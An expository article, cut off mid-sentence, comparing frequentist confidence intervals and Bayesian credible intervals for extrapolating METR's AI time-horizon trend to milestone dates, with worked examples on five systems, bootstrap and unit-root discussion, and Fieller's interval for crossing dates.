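# Frequentist trend extrapolation and Bayesian forecasting of AI milestones

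## Trend lines, priors and the data they are applied to

Forecasts of AI milestones estimate when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing a month of a software engineer's work unaided. In trend extrapolation, a common method, the forecaster fits a curve to past measurements, extends it, and reads off the date at which it reaches a chosen threshold. The usual error bars on such a fit are frequentist, meaning they describe how a procedure would behave over many repeated samples. Bayesian forecasters start with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, called a prior, and update it on measurements, often the same ones used in trend extrapolation.

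Many of those measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit. METR estimates an AI system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Suppose one forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of these horizons and reports that it reaches one working month in 2028, with a 95% confidence interval around the date. A second forecaster puts a prior on the growth rate, updates it on the same horizons, and reports a range with a 95% probability of containing the true date. The two ranges differ by only a few weeks, but they have different meanings, because a 95% confidence interval does not by itself give a 95% probability that the true date falls inside it.

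In January 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon of AI systems released since 2023 doubles every 131 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian statistical model to METR's task results and estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, or roughly 113 to 155 days. The two intervals are similar but mean different things. METR's interval describes how much the estimate would vary if METR drew a new set of tasks. Moss's interval has a 95% probability of containing the doubling time, if one accepts the statistical model and its prior. Moss warns that this interval is too narrow because the analysis treats the times humans take to complete the tasks as exactly known.

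### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's two-stage procedure. In the first stage, METR times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of each task. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to write custom GPU code to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies.

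Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at Berkeley who reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026 have lengths guessed by an expert rather than measured. Measurements are scarcest among the longest tasks, and METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If the guesses for long tasks are all too high or all too low, the apparent acceleration of 2025 could be partly an artefact. One of the original paper's main authors relays this worry in a later note for METR.

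AI systems then attempt each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of success at every task length and falls as tasks get longer. (METR corrected its fitting method in March 2026.) If *p*(*t*) is the probability that a system completes a task of human length *t*, the system's 50% time horizon is the *t* at which *p*(*t*) = 0.5. The chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

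The second stage is ordinary least squares, the method that picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. METR applies it to the logarithm of the horizon and the release date:

log(horizon) = *a* + *b* × (release date)

If the logarithm of the horizon follows a straight line over time, the horizon grows exponentially. With logarithms to base 2, the slope *b* is the number of doublings per year, and 1/*b* is the doubling time in years. For systems released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Other curves are possible, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) restates the two stages to propose a competing curve.

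Nguyen and Fithian stress that the first stage does not use release dates. METR's way of measuring horizons therefore neither forces them to grow exponentially nor supports extending the trend line past the last point. The exponential pattern and the forecast both enter at the second stage, where the frequentist and Bayesian treatments of the trend are simplest to compare.

### Five AI systems as a worked example

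Five of the horizons in METR's January 2026 release are enough to show the arithmetic.

| AI system | Release date | Years after GPT-4 | 50% time horizon (minutes) | METR's 95% interval (minutes) | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 1.95 | 60 | 32–106 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.09 | 121 | 74–201 | 6.92 |
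| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 2.40 | 214 | 117–480 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 2.70 | 320 | 170–729 | 8.32 |

This example is for teaching, not forecasting. METR had estimates for 14 systems in that release. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed those of older systems less. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It adds tasks far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

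Least squares on the five points gives a slope of 2.42 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 151 days. The points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.35 doublings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the worst fit, about half a doubling below the line.

GPT-4 is almost two years earlier than the other four points, so it has an outsized influence on the slope. The other four alone give a doubling time of 120 days. METR's own figure of 131 days, which is based on more systems, falls between the estimates with and without GPT-4.

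### Likelihood, prior and posterior

To attach any uncertainty to the line, a forecaster needs a statistical model of how the points come to lie off it. The textbook choice is

*y* = *a* + *b* *x* + error

where *y* is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes, *x* is years since GPT-4's release, and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*.

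The *likelihood* is the probability density that this statistical model gives to the five observed horizons, seen as a function of the unknowns *a*, *b* and *σ*. It ranks candidate slopes by how well they account for the data. If *σ* is 0.35 and the intercept *a* is adjusted to suit each slope, a slope of 2.42 makes the five horizons about 25 times as likely as a slope of 2 (one doubling every six months) does. The data contribute only this ratio to the choice between the two slopes. The likelihood alone does not give the probability that either slope is right.

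The missing part is a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknowns before the data come in. The *posterior* is the distribution afterwards, and Bayes' theorem makes it proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Two people with different priors can apply the theorem correctly to the same five numbers and still disagree. Suppose both think that only these two slopes are possible. If the first starts at even odds, the data move her to 25 to 1 in favour of the faster rate, a posterior probability of 96%. If the second starts out thinking that the six-month doubling is ten times as probable, the same data move him to 2.5 to 1, or 71%.

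Real analyses spread the prior over a continuous range of slopes. A *diffuse prior* is spread so widely that the data almost entirely determine the posterior. A normal prior centred on zero growth with a standard deviation of 10 doublings a year is diffuse here, because it lowers the estimate of 2.42 doublings a year by less than 0.001. The ten-to-one prior in favour of a six-month doubling is informative, because it changes the result noticeably. Whether a prior is diffuse depends on how informative the data are, so a prior that barely affects an estimate based on fifty AI systems may noticeably change one based on five. Moss did not test how much the priors mattered, but expected little effect given the number of task results.

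### What the 95% refers to

With five points, the standard formula gives a 95% *confidence interval* for the slope of 1.90 to 2.94 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 124 to 193 days. The 95% means that if new sets of horizons kept arising from a straight line plus normal noise at these same release dates, and a statistician computed a range from each set, 95% of those ranges would contain the true slope. The definition gives no probability that this particular range contains it.

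A *credible interval* contains a stated share of the posterior probability. A 95% credible interval of 124 to 193 days means that the doubling time has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the prior, the data and the statistical model. A confidence interval can have the same endpoints, but it doesn't have this interpretation.

Confidence intervals also depend on what the statistician imagines repeating. METR uses a bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing from the existing data many times. It redraws families of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding tools, also fits a line to METR's horizons, but it redraws the AI systems 10,000 times and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles. Its bands reflect variation between systems but not the uncertainty in METR's task sample, as the paper notes. The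 formula behind the 124 to 193 days assumes that each repetition would bring fresh noise around a fixed line. None of these methods is wrong, but the widths of their intervals measure different quantities.

On METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to a METR note, the lower end should be read literally, as meaning that the bootstrap would draw tasks hard enough to give a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes 2.5% of the time. Its author has no idea whether the "true" horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

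### The slope, the line and the next system

A forecast can be wrong about the growth rate, the trend's value on a future date, or the next AI system's score, and the error bars for these differ considerably. For example, the five-point line reaches 27 hours when extended to 24 November 2026, a year after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval for the line's value on that date is about 13 to 58 hours, while the 95% prediction interval for the measured horizon of one new system released that day is about 9 to 79 hours.

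The interval for the trend line widens with distance from the data because a small error in the slope adds up over time. The interval for a new system's score is even wider because real systems scatter around the trend. If the straight-line model is right, more data will shrink the uncertainty about the slope and the line towards zero but won't reduce the scatter, so a forecast of one system's score will always have some width.

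A Bayesian forecasts a new score with a *predictive distribution*, which averages the distributions of scores predicted by each possible trend line, weighting each by its line's posterior probability. People also build predictive distributions by judgement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a forecast of the best 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, but recent growth looked as if it might be faster, so the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile around 15 and an 80th around 40. These numbers did not come from a formula, but they describe the same kind of forecast as a formal predictive distribution and can be scored against a later measurement in the same way.

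METR's researchers trust the slope more than they trust any one horizon. The errors in the horizons are highly correlated, Kwa and colleagues explain, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks lifts every system at once and leaves the slope much as it was. An outside check agrees. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human working times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between one person and another, would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. (One bias remained untested: if METR's more skilled people took the harder tasks, the doubling time could be off as well.)

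The crossing date, the day on which the trend line reaches a threshold, can shift even when the slope is robust. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at 151 days per doubling moves the date by six months.

### A threshold on a metric and a milestone in the world

Even an exact crossing date would only be the date when AI systems reach a particular time horizon on METR's tasks. To forecast a milestone such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or an automated coder (an AI system that could take over the programming at an AI company), a forecaster also has to assume that a particular horizon is enough, and cannot derive that assumption from the trend line.

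Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of 167 hours, one month of human work, for their forecast on software tasks. They distinguish this from "one-month AGI", an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do the task. *The Customer Is the Builder* likewise presents its dates as an extrapolation, not as a forecast of AI replacing software products.

The caution is justified because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of somebody new to the project. METR says on its methods page that an eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Horizons also vary by field, and according to the METR note they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software. Newsroom America reports that in the update of November 2026 METR asked AI systems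 to design new evaluations, a task that calls for judgement, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This is thin evidence about any one milestone, but it suggests that AI systems can have a long horizon on checkable work and still be weak at parts of research that an automated researcher would need.

The choice of threshold can move a forecast by years even when the data and the trend line stay the same. On Moss's straight-line trend, the 50% horizon reaches one month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032. Moss considers the 125-year horizon a possible stand-in for the automated coder. Expert survey results also depend on how the target is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by AI systems under human direction, cites a survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that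 outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A Bayesian forecast treats the time horizon that a milestone requires as another unknown, with its own prior. Forecasters can learn almost nothing about it from measurements of time horizons. If they are unsure of the required horizon by a factor of ten, they are unsure of the milestone's date by 3.3 doublings, or about 500 days at the five-point rate, however precisely they know the slope.

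## When a fitted trend equals a Bayesian estimate with a flat prior

The line fitted to the five horizons gave a 95% confidence interval of 124 to 193 days for the doubling time. A Bayesian who starts from a particular diffuse prior gets exactly the same interval from the same data. This match holds for any sample of at least three points, but it depends on which quantities the prior is flat in and on how the errors behave, and AI data fit both conditions poorly.

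### The derivation

The model is again *y* = *a* + *b* *x* + error, with independent normal errors of standard deviation *σ*. The prior is flat in the intercept *a*, the slope *b* and the logarithm of *σ*. Flatness in log *σ* means that a noise level between 0.1 and 0.2 doublings has the same prior weight as one between 0.2 and 0.4. This prior is improper, meaning that its total weight is infinite and it isn't a probability distribution. The posterior is still a proper distribution if there are more data points than coefficients and no coefficient duplicates another (Egidi 2022, *Bayesian Statistics*, university lecture slides). A trend line therefore needs at least three AI systems that don't all share one release date.

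*Introduction to Bayesian Regression*, a chapter of an online statistics text, gives the algebra in full. It starts from the likelihood of *n* horizons, which is proportional to

*σ*^(−*n*) × exp(−*Q* / 2*σ*²), where *Q* = Σ(*y*ᵢ − *a* − *b* *x*ᵢ)²

Write *â* and *b̂* for the least-squares estimates, *x̄* for the average release date, *S* for the sum of squared distances of the release dates from that average, and SSE for the sum of squared residuals around the fitted line. Then *Q* splits into three parts:

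*Q* = SSE + *S*(*b* − *b̂*)² + *n*[(*a* − *â*) + (*b* − *b̂*)*x̄*]²

Only the last part contains the intercept. For any given slope it makes the posterior for *a* a normal curve, and integrating over *a* removes that part and leaves a factor of *σ*. Integrating over *σ* as well, with the prior's weight of 1/*σ*, leaves a function of the slope alone:

posterior density of *b* ∝ [SSE + *S*(*b* − *b̂*)²]^(−(*n*−1)/2)

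The ordinary standard error of the slope is SE = √(SSE / ((*n* − 2)*S*)). Dividing through by SSE and substituting *T* = (*b* − *b̂*)/SE turns the expression into [1 + *T*²/(*n* − 2)]^(−(*n*−1)/2), which is Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. It is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, and the tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease.

Classical statistics arrives at the same distribution by treating the true slope *b* as fixed and letting *b̂* and SE vary from one repeated sample to the next. *T* then follows Student's *t* with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, whatever the true slope is. The Bayesian analysis instead holds *b̂* and SE fixed at their observed values and lets *b* vary. The numbers are the same either way because changing the true slope shifts the distribution of *b̂* without changing its shape.

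The two methods' forecasts of new scores also match. At a release date *x*, the Bayesian predictive distribution is a *t* distribution centred on the fitted line, with squared scale *s*²[1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*], where *s*² = SSE/(*n* − 2). The classical prediction interval uses the same formula. The leading 1 accounts for the scatter of a single new system and is omitted when forecasting only the line.

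### The five points, read both ways

With release dates in years after GPT-4 and horizons in base-2 logarithms, the averages are 1.83 years and 6.14. The sum of squares *S* for the dates is 4.51 and the sum of cross-products is 10.92, so the slope is 10.92/4.51 = 2.42 doublings a year. The squared residuals add up to 0.364. Dividing by three degrees of freedom and taking the square root gives *s* = 0.348, and dividing *s* by √4.51 gives the slope's standard error, 0.164.

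With three degrees of freedom, 95% of the *t* distribution lies within 3.18 standard errors of the centre, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. The interval is therefore 2.42 ± 0.52, or 1.90 to 2.94 doublings a year, which converts to the doubling times of 124 to 193 days quoted above.

In the 2019–2025 trend, horizons double every 207 days, or 1.76 times a year. The five-point estimate is 3.99 standard errors above that rate. A classical statistician testing whether the trend still holds reports a one-sided p-value of 0.014, meaning that if it did, 1.4% of repeated samples would give an estimate at least that many standard errors too fast. A Bayesian with the flat prior reports a 1.4% probability that the doubling time is 207 days or longer.

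The p-value justifies rejecting the sceptic's rate under a rule that wrongly rejects a true rate at most 5% of the time. Unlike the p-value, the posterior probability can be used as betting odds, here about 70 to 1, and multiplied by other probabilities in a larger calculation. One such calculation produces the predictive distribution, which gives about a one in six chance that a system released on 24 November 2026 will have a horizon longer than a 40-hour working week. A classical prediction interval has a success rate over many forecasts but doesn't give a probability for that particular release.

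Because the two intervals have the same endpoints, the flat-prior 95% credible interval also covers the true slope in 95% of repeated samples. Anyone who accepts the flat prior can also read the 95% confidence interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true slope.

Hardly anybody holds a flat prior, though. It makes shrinking horizons as probable as growing ones and puts nearly all its weight on slopes far outside anything ever observed. This does little harm, because the data rule out those slopes. The bigger problem is that a flat prior ignores what the forecaster already knew, such as the rate at which horizons doubled before 2023. The odds of 70 to 1 therefore apply to someone who knew nothing about AI progress before seeing these five numbers.

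### What the prior is flat in

*Asymptotics and connections to non-Bayesian approaches*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* by Andrew Gelman and colleagues, makes the case for calling a flat prior objective depend on how much information the data contain. Data on five systems contain little, which weakens that case.

Changing the prior from flat in log *σ* to flat in *σ*, which sounds equally neutral, widens the interval. The posterior for the slope is still a *t* distribution with the same centre, but it has two degrees of freedom instead of three. The 95% interval for the slope becomes two-thirds wider, and the corresponding interval for the doubling time goes from 124–193 days to 111–235. With 14 systems, the same change would widen the slope interval by about 5%.

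A prior flat in the doubling time is far worse, because on the five points it gives no posterior at all. A forecaster might well choose it, since people quote growth in doubling times. As the doubling time goes to infinity, the slope goes to zero. The likelihood of zero growth is about 5,400 times lower than that of the best slope, but it is not zero. Very long doubling times therefore each get a small but nearly constant weight, and over an infinite range these weights add up to infinity.

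Capping the doubling time at ten years restores a proper posterior. Its median is about 154 days, almost the same as before, but the 95% interval now runs from 129 days to roughly two years. The upper limit is so high because a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails, and the prior that is flat in doubling time magnifies them.

The interval of 124 to 193 days therefore matches the result from one of several reasonable diffuse priors. Conventional software prints it with no mention of a prior. With five systems, the choice among those priors changes the interval considerably, although its centre stays nearly the same.

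### The bootstrap as an approximate posterior

METR computes its intervals with the bootstrap described earlier, not the *t* formula. The spread of the resampled doubling times resembles a posterior distribution, and Donald Rubin showed how closely in *The Bayesian Bootstrap* (1981).

An ordinary bootstrap of *n* observations gives each one a random weight, the number of times it appears in the draw divided by *n*. Rubin's version draws the weights from a continuous distribution in which every set of non-negative weights that add up to one is equally likely. He proved that the resulting distribution is an exact posterior under a very diffuse prior on how often each observed value occurs in the population. The two kinds of weight have the same average, and their variances differ by a factor of (*n* + 1)/*n*, which is a negligible difference for a suite of 228 tasks.

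The parametric bootstrap simulates new datasets from a fitted statistical model and refits the model to each one. In *Bayesian Inference and the Parametric Bootstrap* (2012), Bradley Efron showed that suitably weighting these fits turns them into a Bayesian posterior, for any prior. Without the weights, the fits can still be a decent approximation to the posterior when the prior is diffuse and the data are plentiful.

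With only five data points, simulating from the fitted trend gives a narrower range of doubling times than the flat-prior posterior. When horizons are simulated around the fitted line with *σ* held at 0.348, the slopes are normally distributed, and the middle 95% of them correspond to doubling times of 133 to 174 days. The middle 95% of the flat-prior posterior runs from 124 to 193 days. The simulation's range is narrower because it treats the noise level as known, although three degrees of freedom leave it very uncertain.

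Resampling the AI systems goes wrong in a different way. There are only 3,125 ways to draw five systems from five with replacement, so the whole distribution can be worked out. About a third of the draws leave out GPT-4, which leaves only nine months of 2025 from which to estimate the trend. One draw in a hundred contains only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which were released 51 days apart, and gives a doubling time of 50 days. Across all the draws, the middle 95% of doubling times run from 89 to 165 days. That range is shifted well towards faster growth compared with the *t* interval of 124 to 193 days, because the slope depends heavily on GPT-4, the one early system, and many draws omit it.

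Kwa and colleagues avoid this problem in their main interval by holding the AI systems fixed, and they perturb the set of systems only in a separate sensitivity check. In Rubin's terms, METR's main interval approximates a posterior for the slope that these same systems would show if METR tested them on every task in the population from which its suite came. It does not use the scatter of systems around the trend line, which is the whole basis of the *t* interval.

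Rubin himself criticized both the ordinary and the Bayesian bootstrap for assuming, in effect, that every value that can occur has already occurred in the sample. If METR's task suite lacks some kind of task, resampling the suite more times can't represent it.

METR's change of suite in January 2026 supports this to some extent. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, and the estimate fell to 131 days. That is just inside the old interval, but the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap heavily. The sets of AI systems also differed slightly. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which resampling the old suite could not have accounted for.

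The approximation is also poor when a result depends on only a few tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval was 4.4 times the estimated horizon on the old suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and is 2.3 times the estimate with 31 such tasks. The problem affects doubling times less than single horizons.

### METR's 131 days and Moss's 4.3 months

The closest real comparison of the two approaches is between METR's doubling time since 2023 and Moss's. Their central estimates are practically identical, since 4.3 months is about 131 days.

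| | METR | Moss |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 131 days | 4.3 months (131 days) |
| 95% interval | 107–161 days | 3.7–5.1 months (about 113–155 days) |
| Type of interval | Confidence interval from a bootstrap | Credible interval from a posterior |
| AI systems | 14 on the January 2026 suite | The same suite's data, with GPT-5.2 added |
| Fitting | One curve per system, then a line through the horizons | Abilities, task difficulties and trend in one step |
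| Tasks of equal length | Equally hard | Each has its own difficulty |
| Human times | Taken as known | Taken as known |

Moss's statistical model comes from educational testing, where an examiner has to separate the ability of the students from the difficulty of the questions. In Moss's version, the AI systems are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's expected difficulty rises with the logarithm of its human working time, and a random term allows the task to be harder or easier than expected for its length. METR's first stage has no such term. Ability follows a trend over time, here a straight line, though Moss also tried other curves.

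The two analyses therefore fit different statistical models, and the derivation above doesn't imply that they should agree. Moss's interval is also about a fifth narrower, but the widths aren't directly comparable, because METR's interval includes the variation from new tasks and attempts, while Moss's is conditional on the existing attempts.

The agreement still suggests that Moss's priors did not strongly affect the growth rate. If they had, the two central estimates would probably differ, unless another difference between the methods cancelled the effect. The match also suggests that the growth rate doesn't depend much on whether an analysis treats tasks of equal length as equally hard. It is much weaker evidence that 131 days is right, because both analyses use METR's attempts and human times and would share any error in them. A better test of the equivalence would be to fit Moss's statistical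 model to the same attempts twice, once by maximum likelihood, the classical method, and once with his priors.

### Record-setters, shared developers and shared tasks

The equivalence assumes independent normal errors. When that assumption fails, the confidence interval and the flat-prior credible interval are usually both wrong. Using the same wrong likelihood for both still produces identical intervals, so their agreement is not evidence that either is correct.

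METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 systems it had measured on the old suite, partly because some had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to affect the trend. The worked example is more selective. Each of its five systems has a longer horizon than the one before, so the series can only rise. Even if ability did not change and measured horizons simply varied with a standard deviation of 0.35 doublings, the best of 33 systems would on average lie 0.7 doublings above the typical one.

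Fitting only record-setting systems introduces a bias, but it is small compared with the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4 set no record when it came out in May 2025, five weeks after o3, with a horizon of 101 minutes against o3's 121. Including it gives a doubling time of 153 days, with an interval of 129 to 187 days, which hardly differs from the result on five points. The selection would matter more in a slow period, when luck would account for a larger share of any new record.

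Testing every system on the same tasks is less of a problem. If the shared tasks introduce an error that shifts every system's horizon by the same factor, only the intercept changes. The residuals and the slope's standard error stay the same, so the slope's interval remains valid as both a confidence interval and a credible interval.

Systems from the same developer may share errors, for instance if one company trains more heavily than another on the kind of work METR tests. Three of the five systems come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Giving each company its own intercept but a common slope puts Anthropic's line about half a doubling below OpenAI's and changes the doubling time to 145 days. The interval becomes 116 to 193 days, wider at the fast end because the extra intercept uses one of the three degrees of freedom. A Bayesian with a flat prior on the extra intercept gets the same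 numbers. The estimate is robust to this check, although two companies are too few to tell how much developers differ.

### Errors that persist

A more serious failure occurs when errors carry over from one system to the next. Developers build on their own and each other's earlier work, so after one system lands well above the trend, later ones may stay above it. One model sets each deviation from the trend equal to *ρ* times the previous deviation plus a new shock. If *ρ* is zero, the errors are independent, as least squares assumes. If *ρ* is between zero and one, the effect of a shock fades over successive systems. If *ρ* equals one, the effect is permanent and the deviations form a random walk, a case econometricians call a unit root.

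The two approaches still agree when shocks persist, provided the strength of that persistence is known. With *ρ* fixed at one, the best estimate of the growth rate uses only the first and last systems, and the steps between successive systems show how large the shocks are. From the five points, both approaches again give a doubling time of 151 days and a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, but the 95% interval now runs from 81 days to more than three years.

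This is an extreme case. Most of the interval's width comes from the 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, when the measured horizon doubled. A pure random walk attributes the whole jump to large shocks, although some of it must be measurement error. Even so, the assumption about whether shocks persist changes the interval far more than the choice between a confidence interval and a credible interval.

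The two approaches give different intervals when *ρ* itself has to be estimated. Given the first observation, a flat prior on *ρ* leads to a symmetric posterior around the least-squares estimate, just as it does for an ordinary slope. But the sampling distribution of that estimate changes shape as the true *ρ* changes. When *ρ* is near one, the distribution is skewed and the estimate is too low on average, so swapping the roles of the estimate and the true value no longer produces identical intervals, as it did for the slope.

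Suppose a long series with a fitted trend gives an estimate of *ρ* that is 2.5 standard errors below one. Under the flat prior, the probability that *ρ* is one or more is about 0.6%, so a Bayesian would be nearly certain that deviations from the trend fade. The Dickey-Fuller test, the classical test for a unit root (*ρ* = 1), rejects at the 5% level only if the estimate is at least about 3.4 standard errors below one, so a classical statistician could not rule out permanent deviations using the same data.

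Christopher Sims and Harald Uhlig defended the flat-prior answer in *Understanding Unit Rooters* (1991). They simulated many series for values of *ρ* below, at and above one, and plotted the true values against the estimates. The estimates were skewed when the true value was one, but the true values that could have produced a given estimate were spread almost symmetrically around it. They argued that the second distribution is the relevant one, because a researcher has one estimate and wants to know the true value. Reading the classical p-value as a probability about *ρ* amounts to using an odd prior that favours values of one and above and changes with the data.

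Peter Phillips replied the same year, in *To Criticize the Critics*, that the flat prior is far from neutral here. When *ρ* is large, past values grow and each observation carries much more information about *ρ*. He argued that a prior that doesn't account for this biases the result towards fading deviations. He proposed Harold Jeffreys's prior, which is proportional to the square root of the expected information in the data and gives the same result however the parameter is expressed. Under that prior, permanent deviations became much more credible, and the Bayesian results moved closer to the classical ones.

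Critics of Phillips objected that Jeffreys's prior depends on the length of the series. For a simple series of 14 steps that starts at zero, the prior is three times as dense at *ρ* = 1.2 as at *ρ* = 1. For 100 steps, it is more than two million times as dense. Such a prior is hard to defend as a description of what anyone believed before seeing the data, since the length of a series is no evidence that the effects of its shocks grow over time.

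Sims and Uhlig argue more convincingly about what to conclude from one data set, but Phillips is right that a flat prior on *ρ* is a substantive choice. A forecaster fitting a straight line with independent errors can ignore this disagreement because the obvious flat prior and the classical formula give the same interval, but the two approaches share no such default when *ρ* is unknown.

AI time horizons are too few and too unevenly spaced to settle the matter by estimation. In the worked example, the residuals are one small positive, one large negative and three small positives, which fits fading deviations and independent ones about equally well. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days holds the systems fixed, so it would be just as narrow if every lead were permanent. Reading it as the uncertainty about future growth in effect assumes that deviations between systems don't matter, a stronger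 assumption than either side made in the unit-root dispute.

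## From growth rate to milestone date

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster has to divide by the slope. Let *c* be the threshold on the same base-2 logarithmic scale as the horizons. The line *a* + *b* *x* reaches it at

crossing date = (*c* − *a*) / *b*

The intercept and the slope are both uncertain, so the crossing date is a ratio of two uncertain quantities, which creates statistical problems that neither quantity has on its own.

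A threshold of one working month (167 hours, or 10,020 minutes) is 13.29 on the logarithmic scale, which is 7.15 doublings above the average of the five points. If the line has to pass through that average and only its slope can vary, it takes 2.96 years to rise from the average to the threshold at the fitted 2.42 doublings a year. The 95% interval for the slope extends 0.52 on either side, but the resulting interval for the date is asymmetric, because the line reaches the threshold about six months sooner at the fast end and almost ten months later at the slow end.

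The wait for a milestone is the number of doublings needed times the doubling time, so the date is linear in the doubling time. A common shortcut extrapolates from the latest AI system. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes is 4.97 doublings short of one month, so METR's 131-day doubling time gives a date in early September 2027. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports an 89-day doubling time for systems released since 2024, which gives early February 2027. The shortcut treats the latest measurement as exact, which is a poor assumption because its uncertainty interval is wide.

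### Fieller's interval

The statistician E. C. Fieller worked out an exact confidence interval for a ratio in papers published between 1932 and 1954. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains it as a long series of tests. For every candidate date *x*, the statistician asks whether the true line could be exactly at the threshold on that date. For a trend line the test statistic is

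*T*(*x*) = (*c* − *â* − *b̂* *x*) / SE(*x*), where SE(*x*) = *s*√[1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*]

At the true crossing date the true line has height *c*, so the numerator contains only estimation error. *T* then follows Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, whatever the true intercept, slope and noise level are. The 95% interval consists of every date at which *T* lies between −*t* and *t*, where *t* is 3.18 for five points. It includes the true date in 95% of repeated samples.

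Squaring the condition turns it into a quadratic inequality. With *u* = *x* − *x̄*, *d* = *c* − *ȳ* and SE for the slope's standard error, it reads

(*b̂*² − *t*²SE²)*u*² − 2*b̂d* *u* + *d*² − *t*²*s*²/*n* ≤ 0

For the five points this is 5.57*u*² − 34.58*u* + 50.90 ≤ 0, which is true for *u* between 2.40 and 3.80 years. Adding the average release date, 1.83 years after GPT-4, gives limits of 6 June 2027 and 30 October 2028. The central date, where the fitted line crosses, is 26 December 2027, 203 days after the early limit and 309 days before the late one.

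Many applied researchers instead use the delta method, which approximates the ratio by a straight line and always gives a symmetric interval. Here the interval runs from late April 2027 to late August 2028, which is about as wide as Fieller's but too early at both ends. The error can be much larger. *The Distribution of the Ratio of Normal Random Variables* (Kordas and Petrakos, 2017) reanalyses five eighteenth-century measurements of the Earth's shape, which also leave three degrees of freedom. It estimates a ratio of regression coefficients at 235, compared with a modern value of 297. The Fieller limits are 139 and 755, while the delta method gives 73 and 398.

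The dates for the five AI systems are an exercise rather than a forecast. The horizons predate the correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If that correction reduced all four 2025 horizons by the full 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the central date would move to early April 2028. METR called measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. The threshold is ten times that long, so the suite could not have confirmed that a system had crossed it.

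Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated to 167 hours, perturbing the data 10,000 times and recording the crossing date each time, which reveals any asymmetry in the distribution of dates without a formula. The trend since 2019 gave a central date of mid-2029 and an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 (the paper's introduction says mid-2031). The 2024–2025 trend alone, based on seven frontier systems, put half the probability in late 2026 or 2027. An 80% Fieller interval for the five points runs from early September 2027 to mid-May 2028, ending at about the time the longer trend's interval begins. These forecasts disagree mostly because they include different systems, and a different formula for the error bars would not change that. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to whether the tasks resemble real work, and none of these intervals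 accounts for either.

### The same limits from a posterior

Suppose the slope is positive. Then the line has crossed the threshold by date *x* exactly when its height on that date is at least *c*, so

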